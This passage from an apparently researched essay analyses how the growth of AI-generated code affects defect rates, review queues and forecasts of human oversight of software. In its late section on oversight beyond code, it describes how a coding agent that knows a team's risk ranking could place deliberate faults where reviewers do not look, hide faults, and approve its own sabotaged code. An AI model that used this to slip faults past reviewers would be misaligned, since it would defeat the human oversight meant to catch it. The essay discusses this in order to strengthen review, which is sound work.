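recorded escapes = escaped defects × share that someone has found and recorded so far

The second factor can change a lot when a company adopts AI.

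Faults take time to surface. Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that a bug behind Microsoft's November outage had been in production worldwide for over three months before the failure. (Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it.) When the number of merges rises, this lag makes the incident rate look temporarily lower than it is. Suppose a firm goes from 1,000 merges a month to 2,000, and 1% of changes cause an incident three months after merging. In each of the first three months after the increase, the firm records 10 incidents against 2,000 merges, an apparent rate of 0.5%, though the true rate is still 1%.

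AI can dilute the defect rate by making small, safe changes easy to produce. If 1,000 ordinary changes contain 20 defects found after merge, and a team adds 1,000 trivial changes with 2 such defects, the rate falls from 2% to 1.1% without any improvement in the ordinary changes. This could help explain a flat revert rate. It can't explain Chen and Stratton's result, because they counted bug reports per developer, which extra harmless changes don't lower.

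Lag and dilution both make rates per change look better while volume is rising, so they make Faros' increase more puzzling, not less.

**Better incident reporting.** A company that invests in AI may also buy new monitoring tools or have an agent file its incident reports. Recorded incidents would then rise even if the software didn't fail more often. This could account for some of the increase Faros reported, but Faros has published nothing showing how much.

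Small faults may be reported less often if developers read less code, since a developer who spots an oddity while reading a colleague's code might file a ticket. Customers notice an outage whether or not anyone reads the code. Findings of flat bug tickets and rising incidents could therefore both be accurate, and a firm with both would have a worse defect problem than its tickets suggest.

**Real differences between firms.** An average can hide firms that move in opposite directions. If change failure rates rise from 4% to 7% at half of firms and fall from 4% to 1% at the other half, the average stays at 4%. DX reported swings of this size and concludes that AI amplified the volatility but didn't create it. How firms prepare probably matters. When AI more than doubled the number of changes merged at Spotify each month, the company revised its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo changes,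 according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Undoing changes quickly limits the damage from each defect that gets through, though it doesn't reduce the number of these defects.

The Faros ratio also divides all incidents by all merged PRs without tracing any incident to a change, as Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) points out. A network failure or a five-year-old bug therefore counts the same as a fault that an agent introduced last week. CodeRabbit cites a 23.5% rise in incidents per PR, about a tenth of Faros' increase, from a report that ITPro attributes to the software company Cortex.

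It's therefore hard to believe that the typical change became more than three times as dangerous. Chen and Stratton's flat result comes from a better study than Faros', but it relies on tickets, which miss many of the faults that matter. The total number of defects that get past review has probably risen at firms where output grew a lot, but the data are too poor to tell whether the rate per change has gone up or down.

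### Records that would give an escape rate

To calculate a true rate, a company would need to trace each fault to the change that introduced it, and know who or what wrote that change and whether a person reviewed it. It would also need to follow every month's changes for the same length of time, as McIntosh and colleagues did when they counted fixes for six months after each release. That removes the distortion from detection lag. Counting faults separately by severity would keep trivial ones from having the same weight as outages.

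Amazon says it investigates incidents through a formal "Correction of Error" process, whether or not customers were affected. Linking the records from these investigations to review logs could show which faults had passed a human reviewer.

Incident files still leave out defects that nobody has noticed. To estimate how many there are, a company could have people re-review a random sample of merged changes and apply a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 200 merged changes. One finds 30 defects, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30 defects, or 40%, so the second reviewer's 20 defects are probably about 40% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 50, including 12 defects that neither reviewer found.

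If the original reviewers had already caught another 50 defects in those changes, the company would know all three terms of the equation: 200 changes × 0.5 defects per change × 50% missed = 50 escapes. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the same easy defects, so two copies of one AI model would be a bad choice. If each reading took 40 minutes per change, the two readings would take about 270 hours in total, which a large company could spare.

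## What the data imply for forecasts of human oversight

An oversight forecast projects how much AI output people will check in future, and how well. For code, it needs four inputs: growth in the number of changes, growth in reviewing hours, the time a reviewer spends on each change, and the share of faults a reviewer finds at that speed. The first three limit how much people can read:

share of changes read = reviewing hours ÷ (changes × hours per change)

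Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 400 reviewing hours a month and 600 changes that take 40 minutes each. Reviewers can read everything, and they find half the faults. AI then triples the number of changes to 1,800, and the team raises its reviewing hours to 600, half of what it now needs.

| What the team does | Changes read | Time per change | Faults found in changes read | Share of all faults found |
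|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a random half | 50% | 40 min | 50% | 25% |
| Skims everything | 100% | 20 min | 35% | 35% |
| Reads the riskiest half, which contains 80% of the faults | 50% | 40 min | 50% | 40% |

Skimming beats reading a random half here because reviewers who take half the time still find more than half as many faults. If they found only 20% of faults at the faster pace, skimming would be the worst choice. The detection rate at that pace also has the weakest evidence of any input. Reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found half of the planted issues, but they chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show how many they would find if they hurried.

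### What existing predictions assume

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describes a debate between two imagined futures. In one, people remain firmly part of code review, and in the other, agents merge pull requests without them. The paper calls both "rooted in folk wisdom." That seems fair, since people on each side tend to fix one of the four inputs without defending the choice.

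Osmani, using figures from the code-analysis company GitClear, writes that developers generate about four times as much code for roughly a tenth more delivered value, and that "a human still has to review all four times of it." This assumes that people read every change at the same speed as before, which would quadruple review hours. But Osmani also reports that GitHub's Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. People may still read many of those changes, but the assumption that they must read all of them needs to be justified.

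The opposite prediction is the "software factory," in which nobody writes or reviews the code and automated checks validate it. Human time per change would be zero, and oversight would rely entirely on what the checks detect. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) points out that most teams aren't building from scratch, and compares them to self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers. Cate's own project was a more modest machine check that a PR must pass before its author can ask a person to look at it.

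A third argument concerns how much code arrives for review. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. He says that filter is gone and review is "the only gate left." Gill's company sells code review, and his argument holds only if managers don't bring back an earlier filter once they see the review queue.

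### Why a straight line fails

In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, as Woodruff reports it, firms that adopted agents had 35.7% more pull requests and 56.1% longer approval times. A forecaster might expect another 35.7% increase in pull requests to lengthen approval times by the same amount again. Approval would then take about 2.1 times as long as it did originally, or 2.4 times if the increases compound.

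In the textbook queue used earlier, approval takes 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) on average. When arrivals are already close to capacity, a few more can use up most of the remaining gap and make approval take much longer.

The two reported increases determine how busy reviewers would have been in this model. If reviewers can handle 10 PRs a day and *a* PRs arrive daily at first, then (10 − *a*) ÷ (10 − 1.357*a*) = 1.561, so *a* ≈ 5.02.

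| | PRs arriving per day | How busy reviewers are | Time to approval | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 5.02 | 50% | 0.20 days | 1 |
| After a 35.7% rise | 6.81 | 68% | 0.31 days | 1.56 times |
| After another 35.7% | 9.24 | 92% | 1.31 days | 6.5 times |
| After a third | 12.54 | over capacity | keeps growing | – |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It holds capacity and time per PR fixed, although both seem to have changed at these firms.

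Other assumptions give quite different results. Woodruff reports that review labor rose 43.4%. If that means hours spent, each PR took about 6% more time to review (1.434 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06). If the next rise in PRs adds another 6% to the review time per PR, and total reviewer hours stay fixed, approval ends up taking 5.2 times as long as at the start. But some of the original approval time had nothing to do with congestion, because reviewers sleep and go on holiday. If such delays made up half of the original approval time and didn't change, the queue must have caused the entire increase. Reviewers would then already be busy 81% of the time, and another 35.7% rise in PRs would put them over capacity.

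The multiple of 6.5 is therefore not very reliable. A more reliable conclusion is that another increase of the same size would lengthen approval by far more than the last one did, unless firms or reviewers respond.

### Four ways to shorten the queue

To keep approval at 0.31 days through the second rise, the team in the table would need capacity for 12.4 PRs a day, or 24% more. Firms could probably add that much by having developers spend more hours reviewing. If a hypothetical developer who reviews for 8 hours a week spent all 40 hours on it, reviewing time would rise fivefold, enough to absorb five further increases of 35.7%. The practical limit is surely lower, because careful reading is tiring and people who no longer write code may gradually lose the familiarity that makes them useful reviewers.

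Reviewers could get the same relief as from hiring, with the same approval times, by spending 20% less time reading each PR. This needs no money or management decision, and it may be hard to avoid. Among the developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, the median adopter of Claude Code had been changing 1,618 lines a week, and adoption raised lines changed by 981% on average. A developer who started at that median and had that average increase would change about 17,500 lines a week. At 200 lines an hour, the speed above which McIntosh and colleagues called a review hasty, those lines would take 87 hours to read. This calculation is crude because the average gives a lot of weight to developers who had been writing little, and many changed lines need no close reading. Still, reviewers will probably spend less time per line on the code of anyone whose output grows this much.

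An AI reviewer shortens the queue if it lets some changes skip human review, but one that only adds comments gives people more to read. If human reviewers stay as busy as they are after the first rise and software approves the rest, people would read 74% of changes after one more rise of 35.7%, 54% after two and 40% after three.

**Fewer submissions.** Woodruff recommends generating half as much code, and some evidence suggests that firms would lose little by doing so. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. They measured use by ratings, and the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. New apps may need longer to find an audience, and a consumer app is very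 different from a change to a company's billing system. But if much of the extra output is worth little, cutting submissions is the least harmful way to relieve reviewers.

### A simulation to 2031

Chen and Stratton's model gives the most direct published projection of how review speed affects software output. Woodruff reports that they simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review keeps its present pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

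The plateau occurs because, once drafts are plentiful, the amount of finished software depends on how many drafts reviewers can process. Even much faster coding then adds little.

The simulation projects software output, so a forecaster has to infer what it implies for oversight. If people spend the same total hours reviewing in both scenarios, each unit of finished software gets about 36% as much human review time in the faster one, because 2.8 times as much is produced (4.414 ÷ 1.578). Better tools might let people check just as well in that time, but it could equally be that AI does most of the checking, or that most of it isn't done. Woodruff doesn't say how Chen and Stratton expect review to speed up, and the 341.4% figure is compatible with all three possibilities.

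The answer could also fall outside the range between the two figures. They depend on how fast coding improves, which Woodruff's account doesn't specify. Review could speed up by less than coding does, or get slower if drafts get worse. The estimates behind the model also come from firms with about a third more PRs, and the faster scenario goes far beyond that increase.

### From lines of code to releases

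Demirer and colleagues measured how much of AI's effect survives from the first line of code to a published release. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used Copilot. For each adopter they found a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how output changed in the two groups, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

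| Increase after adoption | Lines changed | Commits | PRs | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228.2% | 35.9% | 11.0% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Agents that a developer supervises | 741.3% | 109.1% | 65.5% | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Agents that work alone | 658.3% | 33.6% | 71.8% | 13.8% | – |
| Total | 1,627.8% | 178.6% | 148.3% | 52.9% | 30.5% |

The last row gives the headline result that commits rise by 180% but releases by only 30%. The row comes from the May 2026 version, which covers more than 100,000 developers. Pipeline Mag's larger figures for commits and projects, quoted earlier, presumably come from another version.

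Developers may take up a new tool just as they enter a busy period, which would inflate these gains. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, though Docker itself may have caused some of that rise. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the AI effect.

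The drop from 180% to 30% is harder to interpret. The total for releases includes nothing for agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves, although their code may well help a person publish one sooner. The two percentages also come from different groups of developers, because the release estimates leave out anyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption. This cuts the sample for GitHub's autonomous agent from 57,377 developers to 7,335. Those who remain are probably more active than average, and AI raised commits much less for very active developers. Supervised agents, for example, raised commits by 62% in the most active quarter and 217% in the least active. But Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern of shrinking gains across activity levels, so the difference in samples probably didn't create the drop, though it may exaggerate it.

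### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining the previous stage's output with work done at that stage. Reviewers, for example, combine incoming PRs with their own effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. At zero, extra PRs are useless without more review effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. A high elasticity would mean that plenty of code could largely replace review.

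The estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 implies that incoming work is a poor substitute for human effort. In the model, if people put in 20% less effort at a stage, incoming work must rise by 14% to keep output constant. If they put in 35% less, it must roughly double. If effort falls by more than 37%, no increase in incoming work can make up for it.

The same parameters limit what AI can achieve by speeding up only the early stages. If incoming work grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

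(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on incoming work, and the exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the incoming work raises output by 43%, and unlimited incoming work raises it by only 59%. The limit tightens with each further stage. Unlimited PRs would raise the number of releases, two stages later, by 32%. (The 59% is close to the 57.8% plateau in Chen and Stratton's simulation, but the models differ, and this may be chance.)

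Those limits may weaken as AI improves, which matters for oversight because they suggest that firms can't get far without human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from autocomplete alone, using people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022. They fitted two parameters to five data points and call the result suggestive. When they applied the model to supervised agents as if these only wrote lines of code, it underpredicted the gains in files, commits and PRs by roughly two-thirds. They explain that agents also help at later stages. If so, the bottleneck moves as AI improves, and they expect the gap between code and releases may narrow. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether this gap reflects a basic limit of software engineering or companies that haven't adapted yet. The results for agents suggest that the second explanation is at least partly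 right.

The model also assumes that people will keep reviewing AI output, which is what an oversight forecast is supposed to predict. It includes a term for how much AI output a person can review with a given effort, and it counts unreviewed output as zero. But Meta and Anthropic already merge some changes that no person has read, and those changes are evidently worth something to them. The elasticity therefore describes how useful human effort was with older tools, and can't show that companies will keep paying for that effort.

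### From code review to other oversight

Code is in some ways easier to oversee than other AI work. Commercial reviewers look mainly for honest mistakes, automated tests catch many of these first, and a team can usually undo a bad change. A person who checks an AI's legal opinion or market analysis often has no test to run, so each check takes longer or finds less. When an agent acts directly on a running system, as Amazon's Kiro did, there may be nothing to read beforehand. However, reviewers outside software may not face comparable growth in AI output for some time. Demirer and colleagues describe software as by far the most advanced use of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields.

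Directing reviewers toward risky changes is a sensible way to catch honest mistakes, but it may weaken a company's defense against sabotage. In the example at the start of this section, reading the riskiest half of the changes was the best policy and caught 40% of faults. An author that knows how the team ranks risk can put every deliberate fault in the other half, and reviewers will then catch none. Reading a random half was the worst policy for honest mistakes, but it still catches up to 25% of deliberate faults because the author can't predict which changes people will read. The true figure would probably be lower, since a deliberate fault is designed to look correct.

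If people catch one hidden fault in four, an author who tries ten times is almost certain to get at least one through, but also has a 94% chance of having at least one caught (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A single catch could expose the author if somebody recognizes the fault as deliberate, but in ordinary code review, people fix the bug and move on. Reverting the change can correct a wrong price but can't recover stolen data.

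AI review is also less reassuring if coding agents hide faults, especially at organizations that let agents review their own code. An AI reviewer may miss honest mistakes because it shares the coding agent's blind spots, but an agent that hid faults could knowingly approve them when reviewing its own code.

Data from commercial code review can help forecast how many hours people will spend checking AI work, and perhaps how much of it they will read. The data are a poor guide to how much deliberate deception people would catch.

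### Whether review adapts or becomes a formality

The evidence from firms so far favors forecasts that human oversight will adapt. Chen and Stratton found that more people took part in review, that reviewers asked for more corrections and that bug reports didn't rise significantly. Woodruff reads the slowdown as a good sign: "The bottleneck is the control doing its job." Agents also free up coding time, some of which developers can spend on review. Companies can also adopt the strategies that developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found most useful, such as having code authors do more of the checking.

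But these firms adapted to only about a third more PRs, mainly by spending more hours on review, and those hours are limited. Woodruff expects the difference between 57.8% and 341.4% to put pressure on executives to speed up review. They could invest in better tests and smaller changes, or they could loosen the rules for automatic approval or set a target for merge times. Approval times would fall either way, and many organizations would have trouble telling the difference, since only 14% of respondents in the survey Kerner describes said theirs had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

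Some direct evidence suggests that code review is becoming less thorough. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after AI agents arrived, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers in projects without agent activity changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the changes to wider trends in software development. Some comparison projects may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would hide part of any effect from agents. The changes matter for forecasts of human oversight whatever their cause, though volunteers' habits may not match those of paid reviewers.

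People will likely keep reading nearly every change at some companies but not at others, depending on how much output grows. Where it grows by a third or even doubles, companies can probably keep this up if they are willing to pay for the hours. Where it grows many times over, as at Anthropic, they almost certainly can't, and the share of changes that people read will fall. Review can still be meaningful there if the company decides openly which changes go unread and has people read the rest properly. It becomes a formality when the records show a human approval for a change that nobody really examined.

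Approval records can't show whether reviewers are missing more faults, so a forecast based on them could miss that decline entirely. A company could test for it by slipping known faults into its review queue, counting how many its reviewers catch during a normal week, and removing the rest before they merge. Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers catch a smaller share as the queue grows.
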